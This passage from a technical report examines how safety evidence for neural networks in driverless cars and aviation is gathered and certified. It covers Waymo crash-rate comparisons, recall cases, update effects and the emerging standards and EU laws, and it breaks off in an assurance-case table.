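Equipment in service meets real hazards every day at no extra cost, whereas nobody could stage the millions of obstacles needed to confirm the freight train's miss rate. The hazards also occur in their true proportions, so engineers don't have to model the operational profile. Field records can also reveal hazards that nobody thought of. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in more than ten US cities, recalled over 3,000 cars after some drove into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

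Most of these records are about harm, though. If a driverless car fails to detect a person at the kerb and the person stays there, nobody files a crash report. Crash records don't show how often the car needed the safety function or how often the function failed, so they can't be used to calculate the probability of failure on demand.

### How far a fleet has to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, asked how many miles would demonstrate that driverless cars are safe. They applied the zero-failure bound to miles instead of tests. The human benchmark, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, a fleet has to drive

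3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Some comparisons need hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths because crashes are far more frequent. He read the distance needed from RAND's graph as a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year. He reasoned that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from killing anyone. But inferring deaths from crashes also requires driverless cars to have roughly the same mix of crashes as human drivers, and they don't.

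By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Its commercial service covered nearly the distance that had seemed impossible for test fleets in about six years, but it did so after release.

### The newest comparison with human drivers

The most recent independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same urban areas and years. It excludes freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a person at the wheel.

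During those years, US rules required operators to report any physical contact, however slight, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. To make the counts comparable, the three researchers read the operators' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 incidents from all companies, they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these.

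| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Side impact or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hit the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
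| Was hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. The interval for cyclists is wide enough to include both a large improvement and a much higher risk. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, based on two crashes.

The choice of which incidents to count affects the result more than chance does. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the sample, of which the researchers coded 25 as "yes" and 39 as "maybe". Waymo's rate would be 88% below that of human drivers if only the 25 were counted and 83% above it if all 372 were, although counting them all would compare incidents as minor as scratched bumpers with crashes that people thought worth reporting. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at police involvement and found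 it in 16% of the "no" incidents, 42% of the "maybe" incidents and 68% of the "yes" incidents, so the judgements were at least consistent with it.

Waymo's peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) reached similar conclusions over 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's later figures, for all 271.3 million miles, the rate of injury crashes is 0.67 per million miles, 82% lower than the benchmark of 3.77. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death is 95% lower, with about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Because these crashes are so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

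Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately because it has too few miles for a significant result. In the IIHS study's human data, drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of having none. Waymo's lack of fatal crashes in the study period is therefore very weak evidence that it is safer than human drivers. In 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about 6. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have at most one fatal crash 1.7% of the time and at most two 6% of the time, so a single crash could decide whether the difference is significant.

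### Objections to the benchmark

Zipper published *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* in January 2026. The IIHS comparison, published six months later, provides part of the answer for one company on city streets, but some objections to the benchmark remain.

The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, as a reader commented under Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. Teoh and colleagues reply that it is legitimate to compare a fleet either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for all drivers and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.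 There is no such comparison with sober drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, nobody was on board to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 167 crashes of driverless cars from all operators. Someone was injured in 44% of the crashes with passengers on board and 14% of those without, compared with 66% for human drivers. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in severity to empty cars. Waymo replies that airbags also deploy in empty cars, and that its rate of crashes in which an airbag deploys is 82% below the benchmark too.

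Waymo also raises its benchmark for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is based on national data, and reporting rates may differ between cities.

None of these results applies to other companies. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, as IIHS notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Jang avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crashes. In rear-end crashes, human-driven cars are the striking vehicle exactly as often as the struck one. Driverless cars were the striking vehicle 0.12 times as often as the struck one (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). This result shows that driverless cars have different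 kinds of crashes, but not how often they crash.

The operators write the crash descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Jang had a language model read the descriptions, and it recognised only 7 of these crashes, so Jang calculated the 0.12 from the contact areas instead. Teoh and colleagues took the crash type from the descriptions, so their figure for hitting the car ahead may be too favourable.

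### From crash rate to error rate

Even a perfectly fair crash rate would not give the error rate of the network that detects people and vehicles. Written out,

crashes per mile = demands per mile × P(wrong decision) × P(crash after a wrong decision) + crashes per mile despite right decisions.

Suppose a person is in the car's path once every 100 miles, the car decides wrongly in one of every 1,000 such encounters, and one wrong decision in 100 ends in a crash. The first term is then one crash in 10 million miles. The crash rate would be the same if the car decided wrongly ten times as often but people jumped out of the way often enough that only one wrong decision in 1,000 ended in a crash.

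Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Austin's school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. The cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, according to School Transportation News. By December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, as The Star reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

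None of the passes that led to the recall caused a collision, so they don't appear in the crash rate. The count of 19 can't give an error rate either, because it leaves out the buses that Waymo's cars stopped for correctly. Nineteen failures in 1,000 encounters would be a probability of failure on demand of 1.9%, in the SIL 1 band, while 19 in 100,000 would be 0.019%, in the SIL 3 band.

The network may also have recognised the buses. According to Waymo's recall report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), the cars were stopping or had already stopped. The software then decided that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on, which is a planning error. For a later recall over cars that entered freeway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as wrong priorities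 "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. Anyone estimating the perception error rate from these incidents would not know which ones to count.

Remote staff can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The decision to drive on was not autonomous, because a person had confirmed it.

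Conversely, a crash doesn't prove that the network missed something. Eleven days later, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who had crossed quickly between queuing vehicles (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026). She had minor injuries. The car had been travelling at 17 miles an hour and was braking when it struck her, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The network may have detected her as soon as she was visible. In Dallas that August, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

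Some records include errors that caused no harm. California publishes reports of when safety drivers in test cars took control because of a technical failure or other concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) covers the year to November 2025. These reports include only errors that a driver noticed, and a cautious driver will take over more often than a relaxed one with the same software.

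### The collision in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) summarises the analysis of the car's behaviour. The sensors detected her, and the software interpreted her and the bicycle as an obstacle, but in the last five seconds its classification of the obstacle kept changing and resetting. The car braked only a fraction of a second before the impact. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking system in favour of its own.

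Unstable labels can prevent braking because a car predicts where an obstacle is going by estimating its speed and direction from a series of past positions. Suppose the software needs one second of positions for this, but the label changes every half second and each change starts a new series. The software then never has enough positions to detect that somebody is crossing. It treats the person as a succession of new objects, each standing still beside the lane, until one of them is directly ahead. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 90 metres in five seconds and can brake to a stop in about 25 metres, so steady tracking for even part of that time would have been enough.

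If evaluators had checked only whether the software reported an obstacle in each image, they might have scored most of those five seconds as correct. The decision still counts as a missed hazard because the car did not brake in time. The same resets may well have happened on many earlier drives when nobody was crossing, and a crash record would not have shown them. Uber's 40 test cars had been in 37 incidents in the preceding year and a half, many of them collisions, but such a count doesn't reveal a fault in the tracking.

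### When conditions change

Engineers call it drift when a frozen network becomes less reliable because its surroundings change. For example, new kinds of vehicle appear on the streets, a camera lens ages, or the operator expands into places where the network has never been used.

Suppose a field record supports a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and the operator then expands so that 1% of demands come from a condition absent from the record. The record sets no limit on failures in that condition, so the only safe bound is

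0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101,

about a hundred times the old one.

Waymo expanded onto freeways in 2025, but its record of more than a hundred million miles on city streets proved little guide to how its cars would handle freeway construction zones. In April 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions, and on 18 May seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended freeway driving, then updated the software and resumed freeway service in June. In November, after further incursions, California barred its driverless cars from all freeways in the state, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the latest construction zone encounters involved no collisions or injuries.

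Moving a driving system to a new city is usually a smaller change. Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. The Atlanta evidence on serious injuries is much weaker. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 30% chance of having none.

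Insurers combine a short local record with a longer one from elsewhere by credibility weighting:

estimate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × rate elsewhere, with Z = m / (m + K),

where m is the local mileage and K depends on how much the true rate varies from place to place. If K were 20 million miles, Atlanta's own record would get a weight of 21%. With only a handful of cities to compare, nobody can estimate K well, and a city with snow may differ from the others more than they differ among themselves.

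### What an update does to old evidence

A field record, like a test result, applies only to the version of the model that produced it. TR 5469 warns that continuously improving a model undermines its earlier verification.

Waymo's school bus recall shows how a software update can introduce an error. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Combined with an existing feature for staying out of the way of priority vehicles, the change made cars drive past stopped school buses, which the feature had not caused before. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, a few days after most of the fleet had received the release. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the fix reached every car by 17 November.

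Waymo's crash statistics pool all software releases. The company explains that dividing the miles by version would leave too little data for each, and that recent miles dominate the total. More than a third of the 271.3 million miles date from the first half of 2026. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it could hide a bad release. The fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in that period. At its average rates, that means 11 injury crashes a month but only one crash with a serious injury or death every five months. Waymo would probably notice within a month or two if an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, but a doubling in the rate of crashes with a serious injury or death could go unnoticed for years.

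### Carrying confidence over to a new version

Engineers who don't want to start counting again from zero after every update can replay recorded situations through both versions and compare the answers. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the update introduced an error:

P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(new wrong where old was right).

Suppose engineers replay 10,000 recorded hazard situations through the old and new versions of a network, and their decisions differ in 12. A person checks those 12, without having to label the other 9,988, and finds the new version wrong in 3. The 95% upper bound on newly introduced errors is then about 8 in 10,000.

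Replay assumes that the recordings represent future use and were not in the new version's training data. Recordings made in July, when schools are closed, would be unlikely to have exposed the school bus error. Replay also assumes that the car's own actions have little effect on what its camera sees. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the camera would see different images from then on, which only a simulator can supply.

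An assessor could also discount the old record, for example by counting each demand on the old version as half a demand on the new one, so that 3,000 demands without a failure would count as 1,500. The factor of one half is hard to justify, because a single new systematic failure can make the entire old record misleading for the situations it affects.

An assessor can also state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old, and continue with conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose a long field record has made an assessor 95% sure that the old version's failure probability is at most 0.0001. The assessor is 90% sure that the update made nothing worse. Whatever the relation between these two beliefs, both hold with a probability of at least

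0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85.

The assessor can therefore be at least 85% sure that the new version's failure probability is at most 0.0001. The worst-case calculation then gives the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 0.001:

| Confidence that the update made nothing worse | Starting confidence in the new version | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 |
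| 90% | 85% | 1,344 |
| 70% | 65% | 2,583 |
| 50% | 45% | 3,493 |

Without earlier evidence, the classical method requires 2,995 tests. The field record reduces that number by more than half at 90%, but not at all at 50%.

The first column therefore needs its own evidence, and the obvious source is the supplier's history of updates. If 2 of its last 20 releases introduced a dangerous error, 90% is a fair starting estimate of the probability that a new release introduces none, provided that somebody would have noticed such errors in the other 18. For the school bus release, Waymo's own monitoring caught the first known case and cameras on the buses gave outsiders a separate count, but most wrong decisions happen where there is no second camera.

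Releasing an update gradually limits the harm if the update is less safe than the assessor believed, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. If Waymo gave a new version to 5% of its cars for a week, those cars would together drive about 200,000 miles, with roughly a one in eight chance of at least one injury crash. Engineers could learn more that week by checking the cars' decisions than by waiting for crashes.

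## What certifiers accept, and why the question is still open

A supplier may bring a certifier a test run with no failures, some proofs, a monitor and several years of field records. The certifier has to decide what this evidence shows when taken together. The established rules for software offer little help, because they don't require an estimate of how often a program is wrong.

Those rules rely on a chain of documents. The National Academies describe the usual scheme, the V-model, in which engineers work down one arm of the V from safety requirements through design to code, then up the other through tests. Suppose a valve must close when the pressure exceeds 10 bar. A requirement states that limit, a line of code compares the pressure with it, and two tests check the program at 9.9 and 10.1 bar. An assessor can pick any of these and ask to see the others. If the chain is complete, and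 the engineers worked as carefully as the SIL or design assurance level requires, the assessor accepts the program without requiring a failure probability.

A trained network has no readable code linking its requirements to its tests. Engineers can write the requirement "Stop if a person is on the track" and test it, but no line of code defines a person. In conventional software, an assessor can find a fault by reading a line that compares a pressure with 12 bar instead of the required 10, but reading one of a network's millions of parameters doesn't reveal such a fault. The National Academies conclude that most of the known techniques against systematic software failures do not carry over to machine learning, because nobody develops a network from a specification.

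A network also still makes some errors after the best training. A conventional program may contain faults too, but an assessor can proceed as though careful development had removed them. The assessor cannot do this with a network, because the supplier's test report lists the images the network got wrong.

The National Academies illustrate the gap with ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs on which an error rate of 5% counts as excellent, while the most critical subsystems must keep their failure rate below 10⁻⁹. They consider it essentially impossible to close this gap by statistical learning alone. However, the 5% is a share of single photographs, while the 10⁻⁹ is normally a rate of dangerous failures per hour. In Pai's braking system, a miss rate of 10% per image would leave only about 5 in 100,000 signs unconfirmed if the misses were independent. The National Academies' conclusion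 still holds for the strictest targets, because no practical amount of testing can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ in any unit.

Specialists disagree about what should replace the missing part of the chain. Some want certifiers to accept a measured failure probability as evidence. Others want the rigour of development to remain the basis for certification, and a more cautious group would keep the network out of the decision altogether.

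### Accepting a measured failure probability

The case for measuring the network's error rate starts from the fault tree. Suppose hardware faults disable an alert on 1 flight in 10,000 and the network misses a sign on 2 flights in 10,000. The alert then fails on about 3 flights in 10,000. A fault tree that leaves out the network, as aviation practice leaves out conventional software, gives 1 in 10,000. Leaving out a part is reasonable if engineers expect it to have no faults left, but they know the network's miss rate isn't zero.

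A frozen network is deterministic, but it still has a failure probability because its inputs vary. Pai proves that this probability equals the generalisation error. This is the average penalty for a model's answers on new data, here 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one. Developers already try to estimate this error, which is the number a certifier would need.

Ladkin cites research that found networks in public use whose decisions depended on the order of their training data. Two teams could follow the same procedure with the same images, shuffle them differently, and end up with networks that make different mistakes. Because their process records would look alike, an assessor would have to test the finished networks to find out which was better.

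Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a design assurance level for the development work and a numerical safety objective for the component. He notes that the machine learning guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in 2024 proposes a link between safety objectives and model metrics but does not explain how to derive one from the other. He tries to supply that step with his own method.

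Statistical evaluation of safety software remains controversial, as Ladkin remarks, even though it could in theory deal with software whose inner workings nobody can analyse. The dispute predates neural networks. A certifier who accepts a measured probability also accepts the supplier's account of what the machine will encounter and the claim that the tests were independent. An assessor could examine each of the few hundred tests that a SIL 2 limit requires, but could hardly do so for the tens of thousands that SIL 4 requires, most of which will probably come from a simulator. The case for accepting a measured probability is therefore much stronger at SIL 1 than at SIL 4.

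### Keeping development rigour as the basis

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues against applying hardware reliability methods to these systems. Those methods depend on known failure rates and repair times. Since software failures are systematic, Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure them as if they were random. Even if it were feasible, the measurements would not help engineers find the design problem.

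She also warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended. A driverless car might have a system requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. The corresponding safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could get into the correct lane 999 times in 1,000 and still violate the safety requirement each time.

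The lane example is a good reason to be careful about which errors to count, but it isn't a reason to avoid counting them. Khlaaf's point about design faults is stronger. An operator can use a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 to estimate how many misses to expect, but an engineer can't use it to work out what to repair. Operators still need that estimate, though, and a complete set of development records doesn't provide it.

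A rigorous process for networks also has to look different from the V-model. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, worked one out in two joint projects. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, call it W-shaped, because it adds a second descent and ascent for the data and the training:

1. Engineers assign requirements to the machine learning component.
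2. They collect, label and process separate datasets for training, validation and final evaluation.
3. Before training, they choose the metrics, the candidate designs and the rule for selecting a model.
4. They train the candidates and select one.
5. They evaluate that model on the test set, and pass its failures on to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
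7. They check the converted model's speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. They check independently that the data met the requirements and that the team used it correctly throughout.

Ordinary system tests follow. The conversion in step 6 matters because an onboard computer may store each parameter with fewer digits than the training computer did, so the installed network isn't exactly the one from step 5. If the original misses 3 of 10,000 hazards and the converted version misses 9, the earlier result no longer applies. Cima and colleagues therefore treat it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the conversion.

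Steps 5 and 7 both produce a measured error rate, so even this process depends on measurement. This narrows the dispute between people who favour process and people who favour measurement. Both would want to see the test results and the records of how the team obtained them, but they would disagree about a network with flawless records and a mediocre test result, or one with an excellent result and poor records.

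Assessors also have no track record by which to judge the W-shaped process for networks. With conventional software, decades of experience have given them some idea of how well careful development works, although they still disagree about how much it improves reliability. The report by Cima and colleagues includes a disclaimer that it is not binding advice and creates no expectation of future approval.

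### Keeping the network out of the deciding role

The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) points to an architecture in which safety monitors, developed by traditional methods, limit what the whole system can do. It warns that systems that adjust their own behaviour in operation would bring significant certification challenges if they performed safety functions. The forthcoming specification TS 22440 also allows for this architecture of separate monitors, because its first part covers safety functions without AI that make a system with AI safe.

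This arrangement appeals to certifiers because the familiar rules apply again. If a laser scanner stops a vehicle for any object within two metres, the assessor can certify the scanner and the stopping circuit and ignore how the vehicle's network plans its route, because no error by the network can prevent the stop.

This works only for hazards that the conventional sensor can detect. Let c be the share of dangerous situations that the scanner can detect in time, q the probability that the scanner's function fails in one of them, and e the probability that the network misses a hazard that only it could have caught. Then

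P(failure) = c · q + (1 − c) · e.

Suppose q is 0.001 and e is 0.05. If the scanner can detect 98% of the hazards, the system fails on about 2 demands in 1,000, and half of those failures come from the network. If the scanner can detect only 50%, the system fails on about 26 in 1,000, nearly all because of the network. For the No Entry sign, c is zero. A laser scanner can detect the sign but not what it prohibits, so no conventional function can take over the decision.

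It also matters whether the network can only add stops or can also cancel them. A network that can only add stops does not weaken the scanner. But a scanner that stops the vehicle for every drifting plastic sheet soon annoys its users, who may ask for a network that cancels unnecessary stops. That network could override the certified scanner. If it mistakes a person for a sheet in 1% of cases, the probability that the vehicle fails to stop for someone the scanner detected rises from 0.001 to about 0.011.

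The National Academies conclude that designers will have to build safety-critical systems that can make decisions despite substantial uncertainty about what their sensors perceive. A conventional safety function is one way to do this, and certifiers already know how to assess it. But it is least useful for hazards that only a network can recognise.

### Ladkin's critique of TR 5469

Any rule about where a network may be used in a safety function depends on how one defines the parts of an AI system. TR 5469 describes AI as a combination of a model, which contains the knowledge, and an algorithm, which applies that knowledge to the current inputs to produce something such as a prediction. The special difficulties are all in the model. The algorithm usually contains little about the purpose of the application and resembles a software library, so engineers can often handle it under IEC 61508.

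In the sign detector, the parameters are the model, and the code that multiplies and adds them is the algorithm. A mistake in that code is an ordinary bug.

Ladkin argues that the description does not fit one of the earliest uses of neural networks in safety-critical control. In 1989 the crew of a United Airlines DC-10 lost all aerodynamic controls and had to steer with engine thrust alone. NASA later flew an MD-11 whose pilots used the normal controls while a neural network translated their inputs into thrust commands. In the 2000s NASA tested a similar idea in a modified F-15, to let a pilot keep flying after losing some control surfaces.

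In such an aircraft, a model of the aircraft and its surroundings supplies information to a controller, which contains the neural network and sends the engines commands rather than predictions. Under the report's scheme, the controller would have to be classed as the algorithm, even though it carries out the entire purpose of the application and a wrong command from it can crash the aircraft. An assessor who followed the scheme literally would therefore apply the rules for software libraries to the most dangerous component.

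Part of this can be answered, because the MD-11's network kept learning in flight, which TR 5469 rules out for safety functions, and Ladkin acknowledges that the report gives prediction only as an example of an output. But a network that engineers freeze after training can also send commands directly, so the problem also affects systems that don't learn in use. TR 5469 also leaves "model" and "algorithm" out of its list of definitions, and the IEC's vocabulary has two definitions of "algorithm".

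Ladkin suggests assessing a model by its accuracy, by whether it can provide a chain of reasons for an answer, and by whether the questions it is asked have definite answers. He would require an adaptive controller to be accurate on all inputs within its operating limits. No trained network that interprets camera images is likely to meet that standard, so somebody would have to decide how much inaccuracy is tolerable. Ladkin calls the connection between accuracy and risk "the big question" and does not answer it.

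His critique matters in practice even though TR 5469 gives only guidance, not requirements. He notes that courts and other organisations read such documents as statements of how the profession thinks things should be done.

### Standards and laws at the end of 2026

Besides the functional safety standards, several other rules are relevant to a network that makes safety decisions. Industry committees in Europe and the United States are jointly writing an aviation standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. The EU's Machinery Regulation covers industrial machines, and its AI Act covers AI in many kinds of product.

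| Rule | Status | May a network decide alone? | Evidence of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition in force; vote on a new text closed in November 2026 | Not under the 2010 edition, in Lundteigen's reading; under the 2025 draft, Class II only, together with TS 22440 | Numerical target for the whole safety function, plus prescribed development measures |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, guidance only | Class II, with an "appropriate set of requirements" | A survey of methods, no failure rate |
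| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In draft | The scope includes AI inside a safety function | Requirements on processes, methods and architectures |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Published in 2024; new parts in preparation | If the project's own argument supports it | An assurance argument for each project |
| EASA's AI rules | Proposed | Under human oversight; EASA is still exploring operation without it | Validation results linked to the safety assessment, no general failure rate |
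| ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished in mid-2025 | Not public at that time | Not public at that time |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | After an independent body has assessed it, if it is "self-evolving" | Technical documentation and recorded decisions, no failure rate |
| EU AI Act, safety components | From 2 August 2027 as adopted; the Commission has proposed a delay | With provision for human oversight | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the supplier declares |

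Only IEC 61508 attaches failure rates to its grades, and those apply to the complete safety function. None of the others gives a general figure for how often a network's decisions must be correct.

TS 22440 is unfinished, so suppliers cannot yet demonstrate compliance with it and will have to wait to use a Class II network under the new IEC 61508.

For cars, the standards committee decided against detailed requirements. According to ISO/PAS 8800, as quoted in slides by the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, it is not possible to specify which features of a process or product would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Each project has to construct its own argument instead. The August 2024 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a section on the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, so error rates have a place in it. In February 2026,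 ISO (2026) listed proposals for two new parts, one on definitions and one on general requirements. ISO has since registered the second as a project. It will contain requirements for any AI technology, and later parts will add more detailed ones for machine learning.

### Aviation

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI applications into four levels by the role of the human. At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1 it assists a person, and at level 2 it can make decisions or act automatically under human oversight. Level 3 covers operations with little or no human intervention in real time. The taxiing aircraft's alert would be level 1. Its braking signal would probably be level 2 with a pilot on board to oversee it, and level 3 without one.

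EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal would build this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. It was due in 2026, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), but EASA did not include it in the recent work it listed in September 2026.

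Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published exploratory draft guidance on operations in which the human is remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August. European aviation therefore has no settled way to approve a network that brakes or steers without supervision.

EASA suggests that authorities ask how the applicant selected and labelled the data, whether validation covered normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, how the results connect to the safety assessment, and how the operator will detect declining performance. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. An AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. The paper does not say which answers to these questions would be good enough.

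The committees drafting ED-324/ARP6983 could fill that gap. Pai, whose method has informed their work, could not give details in 2025 because they had not yet made anything public.

### The two EU laws

Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must involve an independent body in certifying safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, even if it follows every relevant standard. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The control system must also record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. These records could help investigators reconstruct missed hazards, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to calculate an error rate from them.

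The word "self-evolving" is open to interpretation. A network that engineers freeze before delivery does not evolve in service, so a manufacturer could argue that the rule doesn't apply. An authority could reply that the network's behaviour came from learning and not from a programmer. The interpretation also matters for the second law, the AI Act, which as adopted in 2024 treats a product's safety component as high-risk only if the product needs an independent assessment. If a machine needs no such assessment on other grounds, the meaning of "self-evolving" may decide whether either set of special rules applies. The manufacturer's reading would be odd in practice, because frozen networks are the most common kind of neural safety function and could receive the least scrutiny.

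For a high-risk system, the AI Act requires risk management, sufficiently representative data, provision for human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, for which it sets no number. The instructions must state the accuracy and how the supplier measured it. As adopted, the Act applies these rules to safety components in products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

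### What has been certified

There is little public evidence of certified neural safety functions. EASA's 2023 roadmap mentions certification projects where the agency was already applying its guidance through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design to fill a gap in the general rules. The guidance covered systems that support pilots and air traffic controllers. The report by Cima and colleagues describes Daedalean's camera-based awareness system as still on the way to certification. EASA's overview of September 2026 lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product. None of these documents gives an integrity level for a network that triggers a safety function on its own.

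A certificate for a product that contains a network may also cover something other than the network's decisions.

| What the certificate covers | What it tells a buyer about the network's decisions |
|---|---|
| The processor and the code that runs the network | The computer calculates the output correctly, whether or not the output is the right one |
| A conventional safety function around the network | The machine stops when it crosses a fixed limit; errors within the limit remain possible |
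| The development process | The team followed certain steps; the error rate is a separate matter |
| The decision itself | The error rate is below a stated bound in a stated domain |

A product with a "SIL 3" label on its processor could contain a network that misses one person in ten. Buyers should check that the certificate names the safety function and states the conditions in which the claim holds.

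The closest case on the road is BMW's system for motorway traffic jams. The German authorities approved it under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping. The approval covers the whole driving function in defined conditions, including the handover to the driver, and assigns no SIL to any neural network in the system. The safety claim depends mostly on the architecture, because the system relies on camera, radar and lidar together.

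### How an assurance case joins the evidence

Both ISO/PAS 8800 and much of the research literature rely on the assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Dong and colleagues published a detailed example for vehicles that contain a neural classifier. Its top claim is that the vehicle is safe enough, and each claim is supported by more specific ones, down to those supported directly by evidence.

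The upper claims justify the list of hazards, the tolerated accident rate and the classifier's limit. The lower ones defend the cell-based estimate of its error rate. Reduced to its main steps, the case looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete | Systematic hazard study | Nobody thought of a hazard |
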